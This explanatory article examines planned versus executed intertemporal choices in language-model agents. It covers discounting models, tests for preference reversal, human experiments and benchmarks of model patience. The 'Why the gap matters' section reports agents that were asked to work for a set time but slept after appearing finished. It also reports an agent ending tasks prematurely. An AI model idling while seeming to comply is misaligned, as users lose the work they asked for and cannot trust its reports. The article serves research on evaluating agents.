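# Planned versus executed intertemporal choices in language-model agents

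## What does it mean for an agent to plan one choice and make another?

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, typically a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. Economists and psychologists have long studied how people and animals make such choices. Researchers now give the same choices to language-model agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question.

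Suppose a company gives an agent a budget to equip an office. The supplier lists a monitor available from Wednesday and a much more useful workstation available from Friday, and the budget will cover only one. On Monday the agent writes that it will save the budget for the workstation. On Wednesday it buys the monitor, although the prices, budget and instructions have stayed the same.

The agent's planned choice is what it wrote on Monday, its executed choice is what it did on Wednesday, and any difference between them is a plan-execution gap, whatever its cause. With a person, an economist would suspect that the monitor became more attractive once it was immediately available. That may be true of the agent as well, but the plan may also no longer have been in the text the agent was working from, or chance may have produced a different answer the second time. Separate tests are needed to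 tell these explanations apart.

### How a language-model agent works

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it, which developers call a harness. The model is a network whose weights (the numbers fixed in training) determine how it continues a text, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. The harness sends the model the instructions and the task. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, such as a search or a purchase. The harness carries out the action with its tools, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again.

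Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) used a small loop of this sort in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. They modelled their test on the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which preschool children could have one treat immediately or a larger reward if they waited. At each simulated minute, the agent reads the time and its earlier answers, writes a thought, may use a tool to ask itself a question, thinks again, and then answers that it will wait or eat.

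The model's context is all the text it can read when it acts: the instructions, earlier turns, tool results and its own previous output. The context grows with every call and has a fixed limit, but recall gets worse well before that limit. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls this decline "context rot" in a developer guide. Developers respond by summarising old text, deleting stale tool results or moving information into notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, Claude can create and edit files that persist from one session to the next. The notes are optional, and they have no effect until the agent reads them. Without notes or another way to carry information over, a new session starts with no memory of the earlier ones, according to an Anthropic post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*.

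The agent has no continuing state beyond its weights and what the harness gives it to read. A person who resolves on Monday to save money still carries some trace of the resolution on Wednesday, but an agent carries it only as words in its context or in a file that it opens. If those words are missing on Wednesday, the agent makes a fresh decision with the same weights, so it is not quite accurate to say that it broke its plan.

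### Discounting and the reversal

Economists describe attitudes to delay with a discount function, which gives the present value of a reward r that is d steps away. Three forms are common in the literature.

| Discounting | Present value | Effect of one more step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ^d · r | The same proportional loss every time |
| Hyperbolic | r / (1 + kd) | A large loss at first, smaller ones later |
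| Quasi-hyperbolic | r if d = 0; β · δ^d · r if d ≥ 1 | One large loss for the first step, then a constant proportion |

Exponential discounting was the working model for much of the twentieth century, according to the survey *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018). The hyperbolic form came out of experiments on animals. Its discount rate k sets how steeply value falls, and a higher k means less patience. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) uses a more general version, (1 + αd)^(−γ/α), which reduces to the simple hyperbola when γ equals α. It then replaces this version with the quasi-hyperbolic form because that is far easier to calculate with. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had introduced the quasi-hyperbolic form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next.

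The parameter β sets the present bias, the extra weight on immediate rewards. When β is 1, the quasi-hyperbolic form is the same as the exponential one. When β is 0.7 and δ is 0.99, the first step of delay reduces a reward's value by about 31 per cent, and each later step reduces the remaining value by 1 per cent.

Now let an agent with those parameters choose between 100 at step 10 and 120 at step 12.

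| Parameters and decision date | Value of the 100 | Value of the 120 | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7, at step 0 | 63.3 | 74.5 | Wait for the 120 |
| β = 0.7, at step 9 | 69.3 | 81.5 | Wait for the 120 |
| β = 0.7, at step 10 | 100 | 82.3 | Take the 100 |
| β = 1, at step 0 | 90.4 | 106.4 | Wait for the 120 |
| β = 1, at step 10 | 100 | 117.6 | Wait for the 120 |

At step 0 both rewards lie in the future, so β multiplies both and does not affect their ranking. The agent plans to wait for the 120. At step 10 the 100 is immediate, so β discounts only the 120, and the agent takes the 100. This is a preference reversal, a systematic switch between the same dated options as one of them becomes immediate, with no new information. In this example, any β below about 0.85 produces it. An agent that ranks the options the same way at every decision date is time-consistent.

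Impatience alone does not produce a reversal. At step 10, an agent that discounts exponentially with a δ of 0.9 prefers the 100, because the 120 is still two steps away and worth only 97.2. It also preferred the 100 at step 0, by 34.9 to 33.9, so it carries out its plan.

With the hyperbolic formula, the agent can switch before the smaller reward is available. The two options are equally attractive when the 100 is 10 − 1/k steps away. For k = 0.2 that is five steps, so the agent's preference changes at step 5, while both rewards are still in the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with two discount curves that cross, and gives the example of someone who always means to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence as each chance to save approaches.

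Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who chooses the consumption plan that looks best today and is free to revise it later. He showed that even if everything turns out as expected, the person will generally abandon the plan unless the discount function falls at a constant proportional rate. With a constant rate, the relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the person makes the same choice in 1957 as planned in 1956.

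The result assumes that the discount depends on how far a reward is from the present. A weight can instead depend on the calendar date. Strotz might care more about champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason does not change as the day approaches. Ericson and Laibson therefore treat exponential discounting as sufficient for consistency but not necessary, because a person whose selves at all dates share the same uneven weights will stick to the plan. Similarly, an agent that holds its budget for a launch date, and cares much less about every other date, need not be inconsistent.

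### Naive and sophisticated agents

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, call present-biased people who foresee their own reversals sophisticates and those who do not naifs. The two types have identical preferences and differ only in what they believe about their later preferences. If their β is 0.7, a naif expects a β of 1 from tomorrow on, a sophisticate expects 0.7, and a partly sophisticated person expects a value in between.

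In the example above, both agents end up with the 100. The naif declares at step 0 that it will wait, and is wrong. The sophisticate works backwards from step 10, sees that it will take the 100, and can say so at the start. Comparing plans with actions therefore doesn't reveal the sophisticate's present bias, because its prediction matches its later behaviour even though its β is as low as the naif's. But if it is asked at step 0 which option it would rather end up with, it names the 120.

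An agent that foresees its own later choices may act differently as a result, and sometimes does worse. Collins's *Sophisticated present bias* gives an example with β at 0.5 and no other discounting. An agent can watch an acceptable film today, worth 6, a good one next week, worth 10, or a great one in two weeks, worth 16. The naif plans to watch the great film, which is worth 8 from today's point of view. Next week it compares 10 for the good film with 8 for the great one, and watches the good one. The sophisticate foresees that it would do the same, so waiting would get it only the good film, which is worth 5 today. It therefore watches the acceptable film now. Because it predicted its own behaviour correctly, it ends up with a worse film than the naif.

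O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the pattern is general for activities with immediate rewards. Someone who expects to give in near the end has less reason to hold out now, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step. When the costs are immediate, the sophisticate does better. In another of Collins's examples, a library fine is $10 if paid today, $15 next week or $25 in two weeks. The naif postpones it twice and pays $25, while the sophisticate foresees the second postponement and pays $10.

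The sophisticate would prefer to stop its later self from choosing. Strotz calls this precommitment and contrasts it with consistent planning, in which people pick the best plan among those they will actually follow. A commitment device is anything that removes one's own later options or attaches a penalty to them. Strotz, for example, took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments although he "could use the interest". In the running example, the sophisticate at step 0 would immediately give up about 11 units of value (74.5 − 63.3) for a guarantee that it will wait. The naif would give up nothing for the guarantee because it expects to wait anyway.

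Laibson's golden eggs are more ordinary commitment devices. He models a consumer who can put money into an asset that takes one period to sell. The delay defeats an impulse because the proceeds arrive only after the temptation has passed. He notes that illiquid assets made up more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion that American households held at the end of 1994, though people have other reasons to own houses and pensions. People rarely buy something purely for commitment. Strotz attributed this to uncertainty, because people who do not know what they will need next year are also willing to pay to keep their options open.

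The office agent could do the same by asking the company to release the money on Friday. Asking would be evidence that the agent expects to give in. Not asking would show little, since neither a consistent agent nor a naive one has a reason to ask.

### What "now" and "later" can mean for a model

Ericson and Laibson list "How soon is 'now'?" among the open questions about people. The question is harder for a language model, partly because the theory discounts experienced utility, such as the pleasure of eating ice cream. The date of a payment matters only insofar as it changes when somebody enjoys something. In the marshmallow test of Manakina and colleagues, the reward is a score of 1 for eating the marshmallow or 2 for lasting to the end, and nobody actually eats anything. A β estimated from such choices describes a regularity in the agent's behaviour but doesn't show whether anything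 like temptation causes it.

Researchers must also choose which clock to measure delays by. In the simplest experiments, the delay is only described in the prompt. The prompt offers $100 today or $120 in a month, and the model answers within seconds. No month passes, so a model that chooses the $120 never has to wait for it.

Other experiments measure delay in steps of an episode. Manakina and colleagues spread a 20-minute wait over discrete steps and told the agent at each one how many minutes had passed, reasoning that language models have no inherent concept of time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) has the same structure, with a smaller reward available at every step and a larger one for agents that wait until the end. Here "now" fairly clearly means the present call, in which the agent can take the reward. This design is also the closest match to the worked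 example, although the agent is still only told that minutes have passed.

A third candidate is the amount of text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, proposed that models treat tokens as units of time. They showed six models pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked which had taken longer to generate. With no timing information, the models were right 67 to 92 per cent of the time, mostly by relying on length. When the researchers added timestamps that contradicted the lengths, the two smallest models fell below 50 per cent, while the two reasoning models stayed at 98 per cent or above. So models use length as a rough substitute for duration, and the stronger ones drop it when they have timestamps. But length can only track time while the model is generating. Between calls the model produces no text, so a reply that arrives after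 a minute may look just like one that arrives after a week.

Models are poor at judging unaided how long they take to complete tasks. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that a model may have information about how long tasks take people and may receive a timestamp, but has no access to its own speed, which depends on hardware and network traffic. GPT-5's estimates before starting a task were typically about six times the actual duration.

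Some newer agents with clocks do much better. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on tasks for periods from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. When asked to spend sixteen times longer on the same task, Astra worked about twelve times longer and Fable about twice as long. In a separate test, the agents estimated how long a finished run had taken. Removing the time cues made Astra's typical error 2.5 times larger and Fable's 1.9 times larger, which suggests that much of the skill comes from reading clocks and logs.

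An agent may know how much time has passed and still not take it into account. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compares models' decisions to use a tool with human judgements about how much time has passed. Most models came no closer to those judgements when they were told the elapsed time, and the few that improved gained between 1 and 4 per cent.

Elapsed time, steps and tokens can also increase at different rates within a single run. An agent may add thousands of tokens to its context in a few seconds by opening a long document in one step, then add perhaps a line during an overnight pause. The context limit can also act as a deadline. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks prematurely in response to its approaching context limit. In calendar time this looks like impatience, though the agent may just have been running out of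 context. A discount rate measured over narrated months therefore does not directly predict what an agent will do over twenty steps or half a million tokens.

### Why the gap matters

People who delegate long tasks usually approve a plan and then leave, but they get the executed choice, which may differ from the plan. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give the example of a user who asks an agent to work for an hour, only for the agent to stop after ten minutes and sleep for the other fifty. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that they reviewed and could classify, the agent explicitly slept after it appeared to have finished. The requested time passed, but the agent did not keep working as instructed. If an agent also controls money or computing time, departing from the plan early may leave it with no resources to carry out the rest.

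The gap also matters to people who assess whether AI systems pursue long-term aims. Asking a system about its intentions reveals only its planned choices, and a patient answer is weak evidence that the system would pass up an earlier reward. Impatient behaviour in a test can also mislead, by making an agent seem less able to pursue long-term aims than it is. If the agent took the smaller reward because its plan was no longer in the context, better notes might be enough for it to wait next time.

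## How can a true preference reversal be told from other gaps?

A plan-execution gap shows only that an agent gave two different answers. To show that its preference reversed, an experimenter has to keep everything else the same as the rewards get closer. Experimenters can easily compare the wrong pair of answers. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) identified the right pair by separating three properties of preferences.

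An experimenter could ask the same agent three related questions about the earlier choice between 100 at step 10 and 120 at step 12.

| Question | Asked at | Smaller reward | Larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 0 | 100 at step 0 (immediately) | 120 at step 2 |
| B | Step 0 | 100 at step 10 | 120 at step 12 |
| C | Step 10 | 100 at step 10 (immediately) | 120 at step 12 |

If the agent's preferences are stationary, it answers A and B alike, since both delays are ten steps longer in B but the decision date is the same. If they are time-invariant, it answers A and C alike, since the delays are the same and only the decision date differs. If they are time-consistent, it answers B and C alike. Only this last comparison is between a plan and its execution, because the rewards arrive on the same dates but the decision date changes.

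Any two of these properties imply the third. In the table, this follows because if A agrees with both B and C, then B and C agree with each other. Halevy's proof covers all dates and amounts. Suppose that at time t someone is indifferent between x after a delay of a and y after a delay of b. By time invariance, at another time t′ they are indifferent between x and y after those same delays. By stationarity, they remain indifferent at t′ when both rewards are moved by the same interval back to their original dates, which is what time consistency requires.

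The other two cases are similar. If stationarity and time consistency hold, then by time consistency the person at t′ is indifferent between the rewards on their original dates. By stationarity, they stay indifferent when both rewards are moved together until the delays are again a and b, which gives time invariance. If time invariance and time consistency hold, then by time invariance the person at t′ is indifferent between x after delay a and y after delay b. By time consistency, the person at t is also indifferent between the rewards on those dates, so moving both rewards together leaves their indifference at t unchanged, which gives stationarity.

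Halevy points out that most of the literature assumes time invariance without testing it. The quasi-hyperbolic agent satisfies it because its β and δ are the same at step 10 as at step 0, so it fails stationarity and time consistency together. Suppose instead that an agent has a β of 1 and a δ that falls from 0.99 at step 0 to 0.9 at step 10, perhaps because its context has filled up. It prefers the 120 in questions A and B, but in question C it takes the 100, like the earlier agent with a δ of 0.9. This agent abandons its plan without any present bias, and no set of questions asked at step 0 would reveal that.

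### Why one session of questions is not enough

Halevy put versions of the three questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia in their weekly tutorials. The students chose between $100 and a sum from $99 to $110 paid a week later. In week 0 they chose once with the $100 paid immediately and once with it paid in week 4, and in week 4 they chose again. The amount at which a student switched to the later payment measured their patience.

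Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time-consistent, or 70 if differences of a single dollar are ignored. On the stricter count, 25 of the 61 inconsistent students had given stationary answers in week 0, so a single-session test would have classified them as consistent. Another 15 students gave non-stationary answers in week 0 but then did exactly what they had planned, so the same test would have classified them as inconsistent. In total, it would have misclassified 40 students, about a third. Of the inconsistent students, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, a split that does not differ significantly from an even one.

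Someone who doubts that a payment will arrive can give non-stationary answers without being inconsistent. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) gives the example of choosing between cash now and a larger post-dated cheque that may bounce. Taking the cash is sensible, but if both payments are post-dated cheques, the risks are nearly equal and the larger cheque looks better. When the earlier cheque comes due and proves good, the later one is probably good too, so there is no reason to change the plan.

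Read and colleagues also found that the two tests gave conflicting results for the same people. On four consecutive Tuesdays, 128 participants chose by email between pairs of sums such as £20 within a day and £21 in a week. On the first Tuesday, 47 per cent took the smaller sum when it was immediate, compared with 38 or 39 per cent when both sums were further off. This difference looks like present bias, but as the later pairs came due, participants changed their minds 44 times towards the smaller sum and 42 times towards the larger.

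In their second experiment, the smaller reward was a $20 gift certificate that arrived within an hour. Again, people showed no tendency to give in, as 19 switched to the smaller reward and 20 to the larger.

### What people do when the work is due

*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) used work instead of money, because people can spend money at a different time from when they receive it. Students at Berkeley chose how to divide two tedious tasks over time, copying blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. Someone with present bias puts off unpleasant things, so a reversal here means doing less today than planned.

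In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates, with each task done in week 2 saving between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2 they divided the same work again without seeing their earlier answers. The experimenters then picked one of each participant's divisions at random, and the participant had to complete it to receive a $100 bonus in week 7. Everyone also did some compulsory tasks before each decision, so that they knew how tiresome the work was and had to log in on every date whatever they chose.

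The 80 people in the main analysis planned an average of 26.6 tasks for week 2 but chose 24.1 when the week came, about 9 per cent fewer. The estimated β for effort was 0.888. For cash received in the laboratory, it was 0.974 using all the delays and 0.988 using only the three-week ones. The three-week estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 1. For effort, 56 per cent of people were present-biased, while 29 per cent had the opposite bias and did more than they had planned. A person's β for money was almost uncorrelated with their β for effort.

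In week 4 the researchers offered a commitment device that let participants raise, from 10 to 90 per cent, the probability that their advance division would count. When it was free, 59 per cent accepted it, but almost nobody would pay even $0.25 for it. Those who accepted had earlier cut their planned work by 3.6 tasks when it came due, compared with 0.9 tasks for the others. *Temptation and Self Control* (Dean, 2022) reproduces the corresponding β values, 0.835 and 0.965. This is useful evidence because people who change their minds at random would have no reason to want commitment.

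However, people may choose commitment by accident. Dean describes a study in which gym members could choose to have an $80 payment depend on visiting often. Between 32 and 64 per cent did, depending on the target. But between 27 and 34 per cent also agreed to have the payment depend on visiting *rarely*, which is hard to explain as self-control. An experimenter who offers an agent a way to lock in the larger reward should offer other copies a way to lock in the smaller one, and count only the difference between the two acceptance rates.

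Halevy doubts that the result for effort is due only to time. Participants made their first division in the laboratory and their second online. The first had a 10 per cent chance of counting, and the second had a 90 per cent chance. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, shows that such odds can matter a great deal. Online workers divided counting tasks between one Wednesday and the next, choosing once on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. When each decision had a 10 per cent chance of taking effect, β was 1.009, which indicates no present bias. When workers knew on the Wednesday that their choice would take effect, β was 0.581. That is a poor guide to the typical human value, since it is far below the range of 0.90 to 0.99 that Reddinger reports from a meta-analysis of effort experiments. Still, the difference suggests that a test can miss a reversal if the choice probably won't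 count.

Present bias can also fade within hours. *How Soon is Now?* describes an experiment with 494 people in Kenya. Some could receive mobile money right after the session, and others only at the close of business that day. The estimated β was between 0.902 and 0.924, but only with payment right after the session. Immediate payment may not be enough to produce present bias, since Augenblick and colleagues also paid cash on the spot and found little present bias for money. A test on an agent should therefore offer the reward in the current call, since a reward a few steps later may already count as distant.

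### The same test for an agent

To run the test on an agent, an experimenter can offer it a choice at step 0 between the 100 at step 10 and the 120 at step 12, and record which one it plans to take. The agent then works until step 10, when the experimenter offers the same two rewards in the same words, with only the clock changed, and lets the agent take the 100 in that call.

The plan should have consequences, because otherwise the experiment compares a hypothetical choice with a real one. Read and colleagues raise this objection to an early study of patients in a substance-abuse programme, in which 26 of 30 changes of mind favoured the earlier payment. The patients could always revise their first choice, so they may have given it little thought or said what sounded good. Reddinger's procedure addresses this problem. At step 0, the experimenter tells the agent that either its plan or its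 later choice will take effect, with equal probability. At step 10, before the agent chooses, the experimenter reveals which one will take effect. The experimenter then analyses only the runs in which the later choice counts.

The rewards also need to be close enough in value that the agent plans to take the 100 in some runs. If it plans to wait in every run, its choice can change in only one direction, and even random changes will look like impatience.

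Three control arms help to separate the causes of a gap:

- **Repeated plans.** The experimenter saves the context at step 0 and sends it to the model many times. Any variation in the answers is sampling noise.
- **A fresh context.** The agent gets the original planning prompt, except that the clock reads step 10 and the 100 is available. None of the intervening work is there, and neither is the recorded plan.
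- **A distant choice in a long context.** In separate runs the rewards fall at steps 20 and 22. The agent states a plan at step 0, does the same work as in the main runs, and states its plan again at step 10. Its context is now as long as in the main runs at the due date, but both rewards are still ten or more steps away.

The long-context arm allows two of Halevy's comparisons. It has the same delays as the original plan but a different decision date, so a change in the answer between them violates time invariance. It has the same decision date as the executed choice but different delays, so a change between those two violates stationarity.

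### A worked example

Halevy, Augenblick and colleagues, Read and colleagues, and Reddinger all tested people, and none ran this sequence on a language-model agent. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the analysis.

Out of 200 runs, the agent plans to wait in 180 and actually waits in 140.

| | Waits at step 10 | Takes the 100 at step 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to wait | 136 | 44 | 180 |
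| Planned to take the 100 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

In the top row, the agent broke 24 per cent of its plans to wait, but some of that could be chance. In the repeated-plan arm, the model planned to wait 90 per cent of the time from an identical context. If the executed choice were another draw with the same probability, the agent would on average plan to wait and then take the 100 in 18 of the 200 runs (200 × 0.9 × 0.1), and switch the other way in another 18. Such noise would therefore break 10 per cent of the plans to wait but leave the overall rate of waiting at 90 per cent.

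The agent switched towards the smaller reward 44 times and towards the larger one 4 times. Read and colleagues summarise such data by the share of all switches that go towards the smaller reward, which is 0.92 here and would be 0.5 if noise caused switches equally in both directions. Participants in their first experiment also switched towards the smaller sum 44 times, but they switched the other way 42 times, so their share was only 0.51. If both directions were equally likely, 48 switches would seldom split more unevenly than 31 to 17. So something systematic lowered the agent's rate of waiting by 20 percentage points.

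That still doesn't make it a preference reversal, because between step 0 and step 10 the 100 became immediate and the context also grew. The other two arms vary the delay and the context length separately.

| Share of runs that choose to wait | Both rewards distant | The 100 is immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | 90% (original plan) | 86% (fresh context) |
| Long context | 74% (plan stated again) | 70% (executed choice) |

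Making the 100 immediate causes a 4-point drop in both short and long contexts. Lengthening the context causes a 16-point drop whether or not the 100 is immediate. The two effects add up, so 4 of the 20 lost points are due to immediacy and 16 to the context. In Halevy's terms, most of this agent's inconsistency is a failure of time invariance.

The two effects might not add. If the long-context plan had come out at 86 per cent, each change alone would have lowered the figure by 4 points, and the remaining 12 points of the drop would have appeared only when both changes were present. Such an agent might resist an immediate reward well enough until its context filled up, and assigning those 12 points to either cause would be arbitrary.

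With 200 independent runs in each arm, the 95 per cent interval for the 4-point difference in a short context is about −2 to 10, so immediacy may have had no effect there. Detecting a true drop from 90 to 86 per cent with the usual 80 per cent power takes about 1,000 runs per arm. But 200 are enough to distinguish the 16-point effect of context from zero, since its interval is roughly 9 to 23.

"Context" is also a broad label here, covering the amount of text, its subject, any goal drift during the work, and the presence of the recorded plan. These may have opposing effects. The plan's presence may have led some runs to wait when they would otherwise have chosen the sooner option. If so, the rest of the context reduced waiting by more than 16 points.

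Even the 4 points may not come from present bias, because an agent that sometimes looks only one step ahead will also take whatever is available. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates several such causes together. It uses language models' choices in three games about shared resources to infer what a model values, how steeply it discounts later outcomes, how often it plans only one step ahead, and how erratically it chooses. Joint estimation predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, while preferences inferred from standard tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. The paper assumes exponential discounting, so it includes no β, and it compares separate tasks instead of a plan with its execution. Still, limited planning could easily explain the invented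 result. If the agent looked only one step ahead on about 4.4 per cent of decisions and always took the 100 when it did, waiting would fall from 90 to 86 per cent. Raising the later reward from 120 to 200 would help distinguish the explanations. With a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.99, the 200 is worth about 137 at step 10, so a present-biased agent would wait for it, while an agent looking only one step ahead would still take the 100.

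### When changing the plan is right

Sometimes an agent should abandon its plan. If the supplier announces on Wednesday that the workstation will not arrive until next month, buying the monitor may well be the better choice. In the numerical example, even an agent that doesn't discount should take the 100 once the chance of receiving the 120 falls below five in six.

Some of the people who gave in during the second gift-certificate experiment had reasons of this sort. One had just given notice at work and "felt pinched for money". Another had remembered a husband's approaching birthday. Both count as impatient switches in the data, although neither person's preferences were necessarily inconsistent. Ericson and Laibson therefore define consistency for each possible state of the world, so that what a person wants in a given situation should be the same in advance as when the situation arises.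 If the office agent planned on Monday to save for the workstation unless the supplier delayed it, buying the monitor after the delay is announced carries out the plan.

True preference reversals are hard to identify in human participants because experimenters rarely know what people have learned between the two choices. Dean gives an example in which someone chooses a snack for tomorrow. An apple is worth 1 on an ordinary day and 0 on a day when the person craves sugar. Chocolate is worth −1 on an ordinary day and 1 on a craving day. If the two kinds of day are equally likely, the apple has an expected value of 0.5 and the chocolate 0, so the person orders the apple. Half the time, they will crave sugar and switch to chocolate, even though their preferences are consistent.

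In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) consider people who may have received new information and whose preferences have a single peak, meaning that options become less attractive the further they are from a favourite. They show that changed choices rule out time consistency in this case only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. The invented agent falls well short of that, since it still waits in 136 of the 180 runs in which it planned to. If it were a person who might have learned something privately, the switches in the other 44 runs could have been responses to that information.

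Strack and Taubinsky propose asking how much a person would pay for each option, in a currency whose value does not depend on the day's events, such as cash in the distant future. In the snack example, the apple is worth 0.5 in advance and either 1 or 0 later, which still averages 0.5. A present-biased person's valuations would shift on average as the snack became immediate. The test relies on the law of iterated expectation, by which the value one expects now should equal the average of the values one expects to hold after learning more. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, equates dynamic consistency in expected-utility theory with this law.

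New information is easier to rule out as a cause when the subject is an agent, because the experimenter controls what it reads. The experimenter can give every run the same tool results, with no news about prices, deadlines or the supplier's reliability. If news does arrive, the experimenter can restore Monday's context and ask the agent what it would do on Wednesday if the supplier announced a delay. If the agent says it would buy the monitor in that case, buying it after the announcement is not a preference reversal. The experimenter should repeat the question many times, because each answer is also a random draw.

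The case is less clear when an agent gets no news but thinks of something during the run that it overlooked on Monday, perhaps that the old workstations only need more memory. The experimenter can add that consideration to the restored Monday context and ask for a plan again. If the agent now plans to buy the monitor, its first plan was probably a mistake that it later corrected. If it still plans to wait, the new consideration does not explain why it bought the monitor on Wednesday.

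## Do language models show present bias when asked a single question?

Running an agent to step 10 hundreds of times takes time and money, so most researchers have measured models' patience by asking about hypothetical payments in a single prompt. With only one decision date, the model cannot break a plan, but its answers can show how steeply it discounts and whether it gives immediate money extra weight, which would suggest reversals later. Some models' answers imply a disproportionate premium for waiting the first month, but that premium is small, and estimates of patience vary enormously with how researchers ask.

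### Three ways of asking

The simplest instrument is a list of choices between money now and more money later. The researcher fixes the delay and raises the later payment until the respondent switches to it. Someone who takes $100 today over $105 in a year, but not over $106, has a discount rate between 5 and 6 per cent a year.

The Kirby questionnaire, which psychologists use to study impulsiveness, has 27 choices of this sort with varying sums and delays. One offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. Under the hyperbolic formula, the two options are worth the same when k = (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25 per day, so a person who takes the $31 instead of waiting has a k above 0.25. The score is the k consistent with the most answers. For example, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today at a k of 0.013 and about $93 at a k of 0.0025.

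In both instruments, one option is usually immediate. A respondent who chooses it may be impatient about every delay or may be drawn specifically to immediate money. Paired questions, like A and B in Halevy's comparison, can distinguish these explanations by adding the same delay to both options.

### Are models more or less patient than people?

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) offered nine models a choice between a smaller sum immediately and $1,000 at some date from one month to 50 years away. Each question was asked 100 times to find the immediate sum at which the model's preference switched. Six models failed a basic competence test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two Llama 2 models sometimes preferred nothing now to some money later, and two others did not consistently value a payment less the longer it was delayed. The remaining three, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, discounted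 more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment.

The early finding that models are less patient than people comes from three models. A hyperbolic curve fitted the two GPT-4 models almost perfectly but fitted Gemini Pro poorly, with an R² of 0.57. The close fits are weaker evidence of hyperbolic discounting than they seem, because Ross and colleagues fitted no exponential curve for comparison.

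In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the Kirby questionnaire to newer models and got the opposite result. Every model had a k below 0.005, against about 0.013 for a human control group. They then raised the delayed payment to as much as 20 times the immediate one, keeping the immediate payments and delays the same, to find where each of two Qwen3 models changed its answer.

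| Respondent | k, standard scoring | k from switching points, median | k from switching points, mean | Questions with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 0.084 | 8 of 27 |
| Gemini, Claude | 0.0016 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| People | 0.013 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

For Qwen3-4B, the mean k is 30 times higher when calculated from switching points than with standard scoring. A few extreme questions pull the mean up, but even the median is seven times higher. The model looks about five times as patient as people under standard scoring, but less patient than people when judged by its switching points. The second comparison is not a fair one, since the human figure comes from standard scoring. Still, the scoring method makes more difference here than whether a model or a person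 is answering. Asking the models to reason first also changed the results, but differently for each model.

Any fixed discount rate predicts a sharp switching point, so a one-dollar change could reverse a model's answer without the model being incoherent, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues take such a reversal as a sign of incoherence. Better evidence is that the switching points imply different discount rates. For Qwen3-4B, one question implied a k of 0.657, while half of the questions implied 0.018 or less. Qwen3-8B had no switching point on 19 of the questions, so its averages describe under a third of the test.

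The human baselines also differ. People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which economists call the magnitude effect. Ross and colleagues compared models with people considering $1,000, whereas the Kirby sums are in the tens of dollars. A model that discounted all sums at one moderate rate could therefore look impatient compared with people considering $1,000 but patient compared with people considering the Kirby sums.

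Newer models give more self-consistent answers than older ones, but they are not uniformly more patient. The best evidence comes from *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), which put the same questions to 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. *EconEvals* asked every question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of them, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's answers. The rate fell from 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.8 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from 6.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 4.9 per cent for GPT-5, but it rose from 5.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

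A small change of wording, the user's name, had no significant effect on the rates in this test. The researchers repeated the questions with 36 names and six models, and the choice of model accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation. Switching to a different test is a much bigger change than switching names, however. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a k of 0.0016 for Claude, which over 30 days corresponds to an annual rate of about 57 per cent. Fish and colleagues put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate over one month at 6.6 per cent. The two studies may have used different versions of Claude, but the gap is large enough that it would be unwise to assume a discount rate measured in one test applies to another.

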